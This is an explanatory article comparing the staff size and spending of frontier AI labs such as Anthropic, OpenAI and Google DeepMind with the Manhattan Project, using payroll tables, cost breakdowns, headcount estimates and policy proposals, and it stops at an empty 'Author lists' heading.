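# Staff size and budget of frontier AI labs compared with nuclear weapons programs

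## What a bomb program and an AI lab must produce, and how size is measured

The Manhattan Project, the United States' program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944 and cost about $2 billion in wartime dollars. Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI models at or near the best available capability. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and a leading lab spends tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly on computing that other companies supply.

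A lab with about one twenty-fourth as many workers as the bomb project can therefore spend many times as many dollars in a single year as the project spent in total. Inflation accounts for much of the gap in spending. A good part of the gap in staff exists because the bomb project had to make its most expensive ingredient, while an AI lab can rent the equivalent.

### From ore to weapon

A bomb program starts by acquiring uranium, mostly by buying ore from mining companies. The Manhattan Project bought much of its supply from a mine in the Belgian Congo.

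The next step, producing fissile material, is the hard one. Fissile material here means the enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear bomb requires. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and only about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to something like 90%. The two kinds of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers have to exploit a difference in mass of little more than 1%. Most methods separate them only slightly in a single pass, so the plant has to repeat the step many times. Plutonium is made in a nuclear reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Working behind heavy shielding, workers then dissolve the intensely radioactive used fuel and extract the plutonium. The Manhattan Project pursued both routes at once, enriching uranium at Oak Ridge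 in Tennessee and making plutonium at Hanford in Washington State.

Weapon design can go on in parallel. Designers must bring the fissile material together so fast that the chain reaction runs away before the heat blows everything apart. The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico did this work. Its scientists tested the plutonium design in July 1945 but trusted the simpler uranium design enough to skip a test.

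Los Alamos, the part of the Manhattan Project that most people picture, employed a small fraction of the workforce. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) reproduces the project's own graph of employment by month, which shows a couple of thousand people at most at Los Alamos and its related sites. Nearly everyone else built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

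A government can buy ore, electricity, machine parts and construction work, but not fissile material, because no country sells bomb-grade uranium or plutonium on an open market. A bomb program therefore has to make the material itself, which is its largest step, or at least own the plants and pay for all the labor in them. The Manhattan Project did the latter. The government owned the Hanford plutonium plant, for example, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran it.

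### From chips to a running model

An AI lab's basic ingredient is compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. It consists mostly of specialized chips in data centers. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them. The chips then need a building with cooling and a very large supply of electricity. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated that a hypothetical national project with computing power equal to 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts. New York City draws an average of 5.7 gigawatts.

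A lab seldom does all of this itself. Many developers mainly rent compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, the research group that published Berg and Ho's estimate and keeps a database on AI companies. Exceptions include Google, which designs its own AI chips and owns its data centers, and xAI, which built its Colossus cluster in just over four months.

The lab also needs data. It collects text, code and images from the internet, licenses some material from publishers, and pays outside contractors to write examples and grade a model's answers.

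The lab's own researchers then run experiments, training small models to learn which changes help and whether the benefit survives at larger scale. Before a very large job, they may also do trial runs to catch problems early, which Berg and Ho call "derisking runs". Many of these steps have to happen one after another, and extra money does little to speed them up. Berg and Ho suspect that these steps help explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort than expected. After the experiments, the lab starts the training run, the computation that produces the model. A great many chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts its data well. Further training turns the result into a usable product.

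The last step is serving, which means running the finished model for users. Every question a user asks takes compute to answer, and this usually brings in revenue. Bomb programs have no close counterpart, since a finished bomb sits in storage and needs upkeep. A lab's total spending is therefore a poor guide to the cost of creating a model, because it includes the cost of serving.

Bomb programs and AI labs thus differ in which work they do themselves. An AI lab's staff design the experiments, direct the training and operate the service. Other companies make the chips, build most of the buildings and generate the power, and their workers are not counted in the lab's headcount.

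### The measures of size

Staff can be measured in four ways. *Peak headcount* is the largest number of people who work on a project at one time. *Cumulative headcount* is the total number the project ever hired, which exceeds the peak when people quit and others replace them. A *person-year* is one person working for one year, so ten people working for six months equals five person-years. *Own staff* means the people on an organization's payroll, excluding employees of its contractors and suppliers.

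The other three deal with money. *Capital spending* is money spent on lasting assets such as plants, data centers and chips. *Operating cost* is the yearly cost of running an organization, including rent for compute it does not own. A *purchase commitment* is a contract to pay for future supplies, often over many years, so adding it to actual spending counts money that nobody has paid yet.

A hypothetical project shows how far these measures can differ. A sponsor employs 100 scientists for two years to design and use a large machine. In the first year, a contractor fills 900 building jobs. The work is unpleasant, so two people hold each job in turn, for a total of 1,800 builders. In the second year, the builders leave and 200 new operators run the machine. The scientists cost $50 million a year, the operators cost another $50 million, and the machine costs $500 million to build.

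Now suppose a second sponsor wants the same thing but lets another company build, own and run the machine. This sponsor signs a ten-year lease at $120 million a year, starting in the second year, and reports only the people on its own payroll.

| Measure | Sponsor that pays for the machine and counts everyone | Sponsor that rents the machine and counts its payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Peak headcount | 1,000 | 100 |
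| Cumulative headcount | 2,100 | 100 |
| Person-years | 1,300 | 200 |
| Own staff | 100 | 100 |
| Capital spending | $500 million | none |
| Operating cost in the second year | $100 million | $170 million |
| Purchase commitment at signing | none | $1.2 billion |

The same 2,100 people do the same work in both cases, but the second project looks a tenth the size of the first by peak headcount and less than a twentieth by cumulative headcount. After two years, the first sponsor has spent $650 million and the second $220 million, though the second still owes more than $1 billion. Quoting the lease would make the second project sound enormous, while quoting the payroll would make it sound lean.

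The usual figures for the Manhattan Project and for AI labs come from opposite columns of this table. Wellerstein found the Manhattan Project's exact peak, 125,310, in a once-secret postwar personnel report. That figure counts contractors' employees, so the own-staff rule would exclude them all. Epoch AI tries to count a lab's full-time, permanent staff and leaves out part-time data contractors. It cautions that companies differ in what they outsource, so its numbers do not measure exactly how much labor each one pays for. For Google, Epoch AI counts the staff of the main AI division, which may omit support workers whose counterparts at OpenAI would be included.

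Turnover matters just as much on the nuclear side. Wellerstein puts total hires at around 610,000 by the end of 1946, nearly five times the peak, and anyone who left and came back may be counted twice. Person-years would be a better unit for labor, since neither a brief peak nor high turnover distorts it, but neither of the famous figures is given in person-years. A count that includes contractors also needs a rule for whom to leave out. A Veterans Breakfast Club history of the project puts the direct staff at over 125,000 and adds that a larger number of other people probably had some part in the work.

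Budgets pose the same problem. Epoch AI records a lab's yearly compute expenses separately from the upfront cost of building a data center. A lab that rents its compute has a large yearly expense, while the data center's owner records the capital spending. Adding the two together risks counting the cost of the same chips twice.

### Why people make the comparison

Much of the interest in this comparison comes from Washington, where the bomb project serves as a model for what a government could do about AI. The best-known proposal is in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security. All 12 members approved the report, whose first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission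 defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human ability in every cognitive domain.

The details look less like the Manhattan Project than the name suggests. The commissioners asked for multiyear contracting authority, with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted a "DX rating" for AI supplies, the top grade in a system that obliges suppliers to fill urgent defense orders ahead of others. Berg and Ho point out that the Manhattan Project had a similar privilege. The commissioners gave no budget or staff number. One of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch. The original project also got most of its workers by paying companies to do the job.

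The Department of Energy, whose national laboratories grew out of the bomb project, took up the analogy soon afterwards. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright went to Oak Ridge for an event at which more than a thousand government scientists tried out AI models. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," he said there, according to the department's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also took part. Later that year Wright called the race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project" while announcing federal sites that might host data centers, two of them former uranium enrichment plants, according to World Nuclear News' *US national labs identified as potential AI sites*.

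In November 2025, President Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and put the Energy Department in charge of it. The department was to bring supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models together on one platform, subject to congressional funding. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes the aim as using AI to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade.

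That is a different undertaking from a race to AGI, and so far a much smaller one. More than 15 agencies had joined by July 2026, with over $5 billion in federal commitments, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The first awards went to 278 projects at 342 institutions. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to speed up nuclear power plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The winners also get access to AI models that industry partners supply, which makes the mission closer to a customer of the AI labs than a rival to them.

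Berg and Ho use a stricter definition of an AI Manhattan Project. The US government must start it, it must pool the compute of private companies, and its annual compute spending must reach a share of GDP (the value of everything the country produces in a year) like that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program at its peak. The Manhattan Project's spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP, which they put at about $122 billion in the economy of 2025. The Genesis Mission meets only the first condition.

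Some specialists would drop the analogy or use it more carefully. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) observes that comparisons with nuclear weapons have prevailed over at least fifty other ways of describing AI, and argues that they are misdirecting policy. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Daniel Poneman (2024), a former deputy energy secretary, stresses that the main actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are all private, which was not true of the bomb. This affects how size can be measured, because a government that pays for a whole program has a reason to keep a single set of accounts for it, and nobody keeps such accounts for frontier AI.

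Some people who compare AI labs with nuclear weapons programs consider the labs small, because they have a few thousand employees attempting something comparable in consequence to the Manhattan Project, which took more than a hundred thousand. Others think frontier AI is already the larger effort, counting the money, chips, power and outside workers the labs depend on. A third group doubts that anyone can infer much about what a program will achieve from its size, however it is measured.

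## The Manhattan Project's workforce and spending

In late 1944, General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, commissioned a classified history of the Manhattan District, the Army organization in charge of the work. According to OSTI's *Manhattan District History*, an Energy Department guide to the volumes, they were to set down "just what the Manhattan District did, and how, when, and where". Wellerstein found the peak workforce figure of 125,310 in the volume on personnel, which also gives more detailed monthly figures.

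### The payroll month by month

The peak came in June 1944, when two workers in three were building plants rather than running them.

| Month | Construction | Operation and research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1944 | 87,732 | 33,907 | 121,639 |
| June 1944 | 84,547 | 40,763 | 125,310 |
| November 1944 | 51,937 | 59,289 | 111,226 |
| May 1945 | 34,815 | 68,928 | 103,743 |
| August 1945 | 25,903 | 62,490 | 88,393 |
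| December 1946 | 3,003 | 38,057 | 41,060 |

The number of construction workers peaked at 90,000 in April 1944 and then fell quickly. The operating and research staff peaked more than a year later. By August 1945, when the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, the contractors' workforce was already nearly 30% below its peak.

These figures leave out soldiers. *The Manhattan Project*, an Energy Department history, gives a higher peak of about 130,000 in its chapter *The Bomb Goes Public* and likens the labor force to that of the American car industry. Soldiers may explain part of the difference, though the Army never had more than 4,976 enlisted men and women on the project.

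The monthly figures add up to about 156,000 person-years from April 1944 through August 1945. The earlier build-up is harder to estimate, but if the workforce grew in a straight line from almost nobody at the end of 1942, that period adds about 76,000 more. On that assumption, the contractors' part of the wartime project comes to roughly 230,000 person-years, or about 295,000 if the count continues to the end of 1946.

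The longer total can be checked against the Manhattan District's strike records. Builders lost 374,867 hours to strikes through 1946, which the District calculated as 0.1% of their potential working time. Operating and research staff lost 86,003 hours, or 0.028%. Dividing each group's hours by its percentage and adding the results gives about 680 million hours of potential work. At 48 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, that is about 284,000 person-years, which is close enough to suggest that the straight-line guess is not badly wrong.

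### Half a million hires

Keeping those jobs filled took constant recruiting. An average of 20% of Hanford's construction workers left each month between April and June 1944. At that rate, the contractor had to hire almost 9,000 people a month to maintain the peak construction workforce of 43,800. Turnover among Oak Ridge's construction workers averaged 17% a month between February and April 1944. Plant operators left at a lower rate. Tennessee Eastman, which ran one of the Oak Ridge uranium plants, lost 6.6% of its staff a month in early 1945.

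At Hanford, three construction workers quit for every one the contractor fired. About a quarter of those who quit gave their own illness as the reason, and the District blamed excessive dust for one in four of those illnesses. Only 2% complained about wages. But hours mattered a good deal, because longer weeks meant more take-home pay. In August 1943 DuPont cut Hanford's construction week from 58 hours to 48 against Groves's advice, and turnover rose sharply among steamfitters, electricians and other trades the site badly needed. After Groves ordered a 54-hour week the next month, turnover fell and recruiting picked up.

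Wellerstein read about 610,000 hires and more than 560,000 departures off a bar chart that runs through December 1946. The chart agrees fairly well with the monthly payroll, which shows 41,060 people still employed at the end of 1946. Subtracting them from 610,000 hires gives about 569,000 departures.

The chart runs 16 months past the end of the war. To estimate how many people were hired during the war, Wellerstein assumed that contractors replaced 17% of the workforce every month. He chose that rate because, applied to the whole period, it came closest to reproducing the total number of hires. It was also close to the average for the two largest sites. He then subtracted the hires after August 1945, which left about 485,000.

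The calculation can be retraced from the District's own table. The monthly totals from September 1945 through December 1946 sum to about 759,000, and seventeen percent of that is 129,000 hires. Subtracting those hires from 610,000 leaves 481,000, within 1% of Wellerstein's figure.

The retracing also shows where the estimate is soft. Because the chart fixes the overall total, the answer depends on how many people the contractors hired *after* the war:

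| Assumed monthly replacement after August 1945 | Hires after August 1945 | Hires through August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 50,000 | 560,000 |
| 10% | 76,000 | 534,000 |
| 17% | 129,000 | 481,000 |
| 25% | 190,000 | 420,000 |

A rate below 17% seems more likely for those months. The payroll was shrinking by half, so contractors had no reason to replace many of the people who left. By December 1945, 85% of the remaining workers were in operations and research, where turnover had been much lower than in construction. Wellerstein notes that turnover among Oak Ridge builders reached about 42% in November 1945, but much of that must have been layoffs as the work ran out. The figure of 485,000 is probably too low as a count of wartime hires.

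The figure of 485,000 hires probably overstates the number of people who worked on the project, because some workers could have been counted twice. From August 1943, the Manhattan District ran exit-interview offices that tried to persuade workers not to quit or to send them to another contractor on the same site. Many construction workers also took jobs operating the plants once construction ended. If contractors recorded each such move as a departure and a new hire, and if these moves made up one in five wartime hires, the 485,000 hires would represent 388,000 people. The real proportion seems to be unknown.

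The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* states that more than 500,000 people worked on the project over five years, and Wellerstein writes that about one American in 250 worked on the bomb during the war. Both figures count each hire as a different person. Half a million is a fair round number for hires, but the number of individuals was somewhat smaller.

### Where they worked, and for whom

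When construction peaked in the spring of 1944, Oak Ridge had 46,600 construction workers and Hanford had 43,800. Oak Ridge later needed far more operators than Hanford. Tennessee Eastman alone had 22,500 employees at Oak Ridge at its peak, about a third of the whole project's operations and research staff.

Wellerstein's graph understates the size of Los Alamos because it counts only contractors' employees, and much of the laboratory's staff was military. In November 1945 the laboratory had 2,261 military staff: 108 officers, 1,917 enlisted men and 236 enlisted women. Adding the couple of thousand people on the graph gives perhaps 4,000, which is still only about 3% of the project's peak headcount.

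Scientists and engineers are harder to count. The District's monthly table lists research workers in the same column as plant operators, and that column totaled nearly 69,000 people in May 1945. By the time of Hiroshima, the Army had individually selected more than 3,500 "scientific and technical" men for military service on the project. Its recruiters searched a national roster of scientists, interviewed students in Army training programs and asked universities for the names and draft status of their graduates. The Navy lent up to about 145 junior officers trained in engineering, chemistry or physics, mostly to help run Tennessee Eastman's plant. The full technical staff was larger, since these two figures omit the civilian scientists at universities and the engineers at DuPont and other companies.

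Only the soldiers and the Manhattan District's civilian employees worked directly for the Army. Contractors employed nearly everyone else. DuPont employed the workforce at Hanford, Tennessee Eastman ran the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, and a Union Carbide subsidiary ran the gaseous diffusion plant there. Construction companies such as Stone & Webster and J.A. Jones built much of Oak Ridge. The University of Chicago, Columbia University and the University of California employed many of the research scientists.

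The larger construction and industrial jobs usually used cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. The contractor hired its own people and paid them on its own wage scale, and the government reimbursed the cost and added a set fee. The District reviewed pay scales, and Groves and the Under Secretary of War had to approve any salary above $9,000 a year.

The contractors brought experienced managers and engineers, whom the District would have struggled to hire one by one. DuPont moved many of its top technical people to the project from its other businesses. Tennessee Eastman drew on its plant in Kingsport, Tennessee, and on the Kodak factories in Rochester, New York. According to Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that he deplored the tendency of physicists to pretend that they had done the job with their own hands.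 He added that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

The government could help contractors who could not find enough workers. The project had first claim on workers whom the United States Employment Service referred to employers, and officials could release a skilled worker to it even if another war plant objected. When normal recruiting failed to produce 2,500 electricians, Groves, the Under Secretary of War and the electricians' union arranged to borrow them from other employers for 90 days at a time. The size of the wartime payroll therefore reflects government power as well as money, unlike the payroll of a company that has to persuade people to join.

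Counting only the project's own staff would leave its soldiers and the District's civilian employees. The project never had more than about 5,700 soldiers, based on a peak of 4,976 enlisted personnel and a maximum of 699 authorized officer positions. Even without the civilians, that total is close to Anthropic's staff of 5,300.

### Spending by year

The familiar $2 billion figure falls between two totals that historians quote for different periods. Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, posted the underlying numbers below Wellerstein's article on the workforce. They come from *The New World*, the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson.

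| Year | Spending, in millions of dollars at the time | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 (from August) | 16 | 16 |
| 1943 | 345 | 361 |
| 1944 | 939 | 1,300 |
| 1945 | 610 | 1,910 |
| 1946 | 281 | 2,191 |

The lower total, $1.9 billion, covers spending through the end of 1945. The higher one, $2.2 billion, also includes 1946, when the plants kept making material for a postwar stockpile. According to the monthly entries, the project had spent $1.71 billion by the end of July 1945, a week before Hiroshima, which is closer to the cost of having a bomb ready for use.

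Of the $16 million spent in 1942, $15 million was a single transfer to the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency that had been funding the research. Spending then rose with the construction workforce. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944, two months after employment peaked. In 1944 alone, the project spent more than two-fifths of its total through 1946.

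Spending in the last nine months of 1944 came to an annual rate of about $8,500 per contractor employee. A common laborer for DuPont at Hanford earned $1.00 to $1.10 an hour in mid-1945, or roughly $3,000 a year at 54 hours a week, before any overtime premium. Skilled trades earned up to $2 an hour, so wages account for a large part of the spending, but machinery, materials and purchased services must have accounted for a large part too.

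The totals leave out some costs to other parts of the government. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which presents figures from Stephen Schwartz's book *Atomic Audit*, excludes the Army Air Forces' program to modify 46 B-29 bombers and train their crews. That program cost less than 0.5% as much as the bomb project. The accounts also exclude the value of silver that the project borrowed from the Treasury for electrical equipment.

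### What the money bought

The Brookings table breaks down the cost by site through the end of 1945. Its total is $1.89 billion, about 1% below the total in the monthly accounts for the same period. Wellerstein added Hewlett and Anderson's split between "plant" and "operations". The two historians did not define the terms, but he takes "plant" to mean construction and other one-off purchases, which would make it roughly equivalent to capital spending.

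| Site or purpose | Cost ($ millions) | Share of total | Part spent on plant ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 63% | 883 |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% | 340 |
| Uranium and other special materials | 103 | 5% | 21 |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 37 |
| Research and development elsewhere | 70 | 4% | 63 |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 23 |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% | 16 |

More than 80% of the money went to the two sites that produced fissile material. Los Alamos cost less than the uranium, graphite and other special materials that the project had to buy. Plant accounted for $1.38 billion across all the sites, or 73% of the total. The United States was paying for a system that could keep making bombs, so the cost of the first few weapons is hard to separate from the cost of the factories.

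The bill was so high partly because the project paid for several ways of making fissile material at once. It built three different kinds of uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge:

- The gaseous diffusion plant, called K-25, cost $512 million. Pumps forced a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules passed through slightly more easily.
- The electromagnetic plant, Y-12, cost $478 million. Its magnets bent beams of electrically charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms curved more tightly and landed in a separate collector.
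- The thermal diffusion plant, S-50, cost only $16 million. It held a liquid uranium compound in a narrow gap between a hot surface and a cold one, and the lighter molecules tended to gather near the hot side.

Hanford's reactors were a fourth route to a bomb, through plutonium. Reactors of this kind need a material to slow their neutrons, and DuPont used graphite at Hanford. The project also spent $27 million on plants to make heavy water, which could replace graphite if it proved unsuitable. Graphite worked well, and the project made no large-scale use of heavy water during the war.

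At the start, nobody could safely have picked which method would work. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's 1945 account of the science, Vannevar Bush, who headed the wartime research agency, concluded that the chance of getting a bomb in time for the war was good enough to justify an "all out" effort. That made delay worse than duplicated work. If each method took two years to try and the planners tried them one after another, a failure could push the first bomb past the end of the war.

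Haste also changed how the engineers worked. Chemical companies normally test a new process in a small pilot plant before paying for a full-sized one. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the project skipped that stage and had to freeze its factory designs before research on three unproven processes was finished. Shutdowns and long periods of troubleshooting followed once the factories began trial runs. *The Manhattan Project* also describes how the 1942 decision to put the Army in overall command had already moved the scientists from dominating the effort to supporting a construction enterprise.

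The early cost estimates were far too low. Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025) reproduces an insider's account, apparently Groves's own, of how the cost of Y-12 grew. The first construction estimate was $12 million to $17 million, soon raised to $35 million, for a much smaller plant than the one finally built. In December 1942 the project's leaders told President Roosevelt that the entire program would cost about $400 million, including more than $100 million for the electromagnetic process. By the end of 1946 Y-12 had cost $304 million to build and $204 million to operate, plus $26 million for research and engineering. The whole program had cost more than five times the estimate given to Roosevelt.

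The Manhattan Project pursued both uranium enrichment and plutonium production because no one knew which method would work. A program that made only plutonium would still have needed Hanford, Los Alamos, the research laboratories, the special materials and the government's overhead. Including $27 million for Clinton Laboratories, the Oak Ridge site with the trial reactor for Hanford, those items cost about $700 million, or 37% of actual spending through 1945. By this rough estimate, uranium enrichment added more than $1 billion. Some shared costs would have been lower without the uranium plants, but the $700 million also leaves out utilities that Clinton Laboratories would have needed.

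That spending proved useful in two ways. In 1944 Los Alamos discovered that its plutonium would not work in the simple gun-type bomb its designers had planned, and they had to switch to a much harder design that used explosives to squeeze the metal inward. A plutonium-only program would have had no fallback. The enrichment methods also worked better together than separately. In 1945 the operators ran uranium through S-50 and K-25 to enrich it partway and used Y-12 for the final stage, producing the material for the Hiroshima bomb. Once K-25 could produce highly enriched uranium on its own, far more cheaply, the government shut down most of Y-12's electromagnetic equipment at the end of 1946.

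## The view that AI labs are small by nuclear standards

OpenAI had about 375 employees in February 2023, the month before it released GPT-4, then the strongest language model available to the public. Anthropic started that year with 85 people and released its first Claude model in March. Both counts come from The Information, a technology news site. Tennessee Eastman needed 22,500 people at its peak to run one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, sixty times as many as OpenAI.

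Those who consider the labs small judge them by headcount. If a few hundred people could build the best model in the world in 2023, and a few thousand can now, then frontier AI takes a far smaller organization than the bomb did. They consider the labs' enormous spending irrelevant, because a lab can buy chips and electricity without adding people it has to recruit, train and manage.

No prominent author seems to have made this argument in full using the Manhattan Project's records, so its strongest version rests on the headcounts. Nolan (2026) comes closest in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, remarking that few people know from experience how to train a frontier model and improve it. But the work might still need many people without that experience. Nuclear physicists were also scarce in 1942, and the Manhattan Project went on to make about half a million hires.

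Investors seem willing to bet on small teams. David Silver, who led some of DeepMind's best-known research, left in 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence. Nolan reports that it raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. It is unclear whether the company can reach the frontier, and a sum that large would presumably pay for a lot of computing as well as salaries.

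### How many people the labs employ

The best staff count comes from Anthropic, which submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US securities regulator on October 26, 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public. The filing listed about 5,300 employees as of September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

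The usual staff figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are press estimates. The Information put OpenAI at roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026 and Google DeepMind at 5,600 in September 2025.

| Lab | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Latest count | Basis of the latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | 5,300 (September 2026) | Company filing, reported by EconoTimes |
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | 4,500 (July 2026) | Press estimate |
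| Google DeepMind | – | 2,500 | 5,600 (September 2025) | Press estimate |

The OpenAI figure is probably too low. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) cited the same number from the Financial Times in March, along with a plan to reach about 8,000 employees by the end of the year. If OpenAI hired steadily toward that goal, it would have had nearly 6,000 employees by mid-July.

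Firms that sell workforce data give very different numbers from the press. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* estimates 10,021 in June 2026, more than twice the press figure, but it also classes the organization as a financial services company, which casts doubt on the entry. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* may be too low, since it estimates 4,013 in March 2026, well below The Information's count from six months earlier. These differences hardly matter for a comparison with the Manhattan Project, because even 10,021 people would be only 8% of its peak workforce.

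Epoch AI grades the staff counts in its database by source. *Data on AI Companies* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) defines "confident" as a specific figure from an official or primary source, and "likely" as one from a credible secondary source, such as a news report. By that standard, Anthropic's number counts as "confident" and the other two as "likely". Epoch AI also warns against treating any single data point as completely reliable, because companies sometimes make false claims despite the legal risk.

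A highly rated staff count can still measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI rates the figure of 52 OpenAI staff in 2016 as "confident" because it comes from a tax form. But the form gives a cumulative count of everyone employed at any time during the calendar year, so a person who left in the spring and a replacement who started in the fall would both be included.

DeepMind's staff count depends on which teams Google includes in it. The staff more than doubled in the two years to September 2025, but The Information notes that DeepMind took over several other Google teams in that time, including the one behind the Gemini chatbot, so part of the growth came from people who already worked for Google. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, the accounts of DeepMind's British company give no average number of employees, because other Alphabet companies employ the workforce and charge DeepMind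 for it. Those charges came to £1.01 billion in 2024, and the British company might have no staff of its own. OpenAI's British arm does report an average in its accounts, which was 110 people in 2025, according to Ingham (2026), *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*.

### Growth and turnover

Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and more than five times as many 21 months later, a growth rate of about 2.7 times a year. At that rate, its staff would pass the Manhattan Project's peak around the end of 2029. There is no particular reason to expect this growth to continue, but the usual comparison is between the bomb project at its largest and a company that is still growing fast. OpenAI has grown more slowly. It had more than 3,000 employees in November 2025, according to Palazzolo and Muppidi in *OpenAI*, a guide to the company's leadership. That is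 about four times its staff two years earlier.

Counting person-years avoids having to choose a date at which to compare headcounts. Anthropic's known headcounts imply between 5,100 and 6,300 person-years from the start of 2023 through September 2026. The lower figure comes from assuming that the staff grew by a steady percentage between the known dates, and the higher one from assuming that it grew by a steady number of people. The wartime Manhattan Project took roughly 230,000 person-years. Anthropic's own staff had therefore put in about a fortieth as much labor, over a longer period, and had produced several generations of models and a large business. This ratio is probably the strongest single number in favor of the view that labs are small.

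Cumulative headcounts make the gap look wider still because the Manhattan Project had high staff turnover, which has little to do with the difficulty of the work. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information, showing that Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for every one who left in 2025. OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The Manhattan Project made about 610,000 hires against 560,000 departures, a ratio of 1.1, though that includes the period after the war when the project was shrinking.

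If Anthropic had kept its 2025 ratio for all staff throughout its history, it would have hired about 5,550 people in total. The Manhattan Project hired 485,000 people during the war, nearly 90 times as many, but its peak headcount was 24 times Anthropic's present staff. Much of the difference between these multiples arises because construction workers quit Hanford and Oak Ridge so often. Refilling the same job does not make a reactor proportionally harder to build, so the headcount comparison is the better guide.

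### Researchers and sales staff

A company's headcount includes people who sell the models as well as people who build them. No lab in the table publishes a full breakdown, but job advertisements give some idea of where the growth is. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson 2026), a study for Epoch AI, categorizes the openings that several leading labs listed in early March 2026. Its "go-to-market" category covers sales and related work, including technical staff who help customers use AI.

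| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of go-to-market), a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Anthropic was advertising more than two sales-related roles for every research role, and OpenAI was advertising four. These ratios suggest that much of the recent growth has gone into sales, which supports the view that building a model takes few people.

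Job openings do not show how many people a lab employs, however. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. A single advertisement for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. In their data, OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development made up 3% of its listed roles, which implies about 700 listings in all. In the same month, the company was planning to add about 3,500 people by the end of the year, so either many listings stood for several hires each or most of the listings had yet to appear.

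Advertisements may also miss research hiring, since labs often recruit researchers directly from one another. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki's data.

The same data give a rough upper limit on Anthropic's technical staff. Zeki's count includes research scientists, research and machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a title that labs give to many kinds of engineer. It excludes managers, executives, interns and anyone who deals with customers. Counted this way, Anthropic's technical staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022. If all 85 people who worked there at the start of 2023 had belonged to this group, it would have grown at that rate to about 2,400 by August 2026, fewer than half of the company's employees.

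The estimate drops to about 640 people if research made up 12 percent of Anthropic's staff of 5,300, as it did of the company's job openings. The true share is probably higher, because the company was hiring for research long before it had much to sell. So the number of people at Anthropic who develop models is probably between 640 and 2,400, and much of that range depends on which engineers are counted.

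Zeki tracks 20,900 people in such roles across ten companies, though it cautions that public information may miss some. Tennessee Eastman alone employed more people than that at Oak Ridge. But a count of people leaves out the growing share of work that labs give to AI agents. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that by August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor.

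### Author lists

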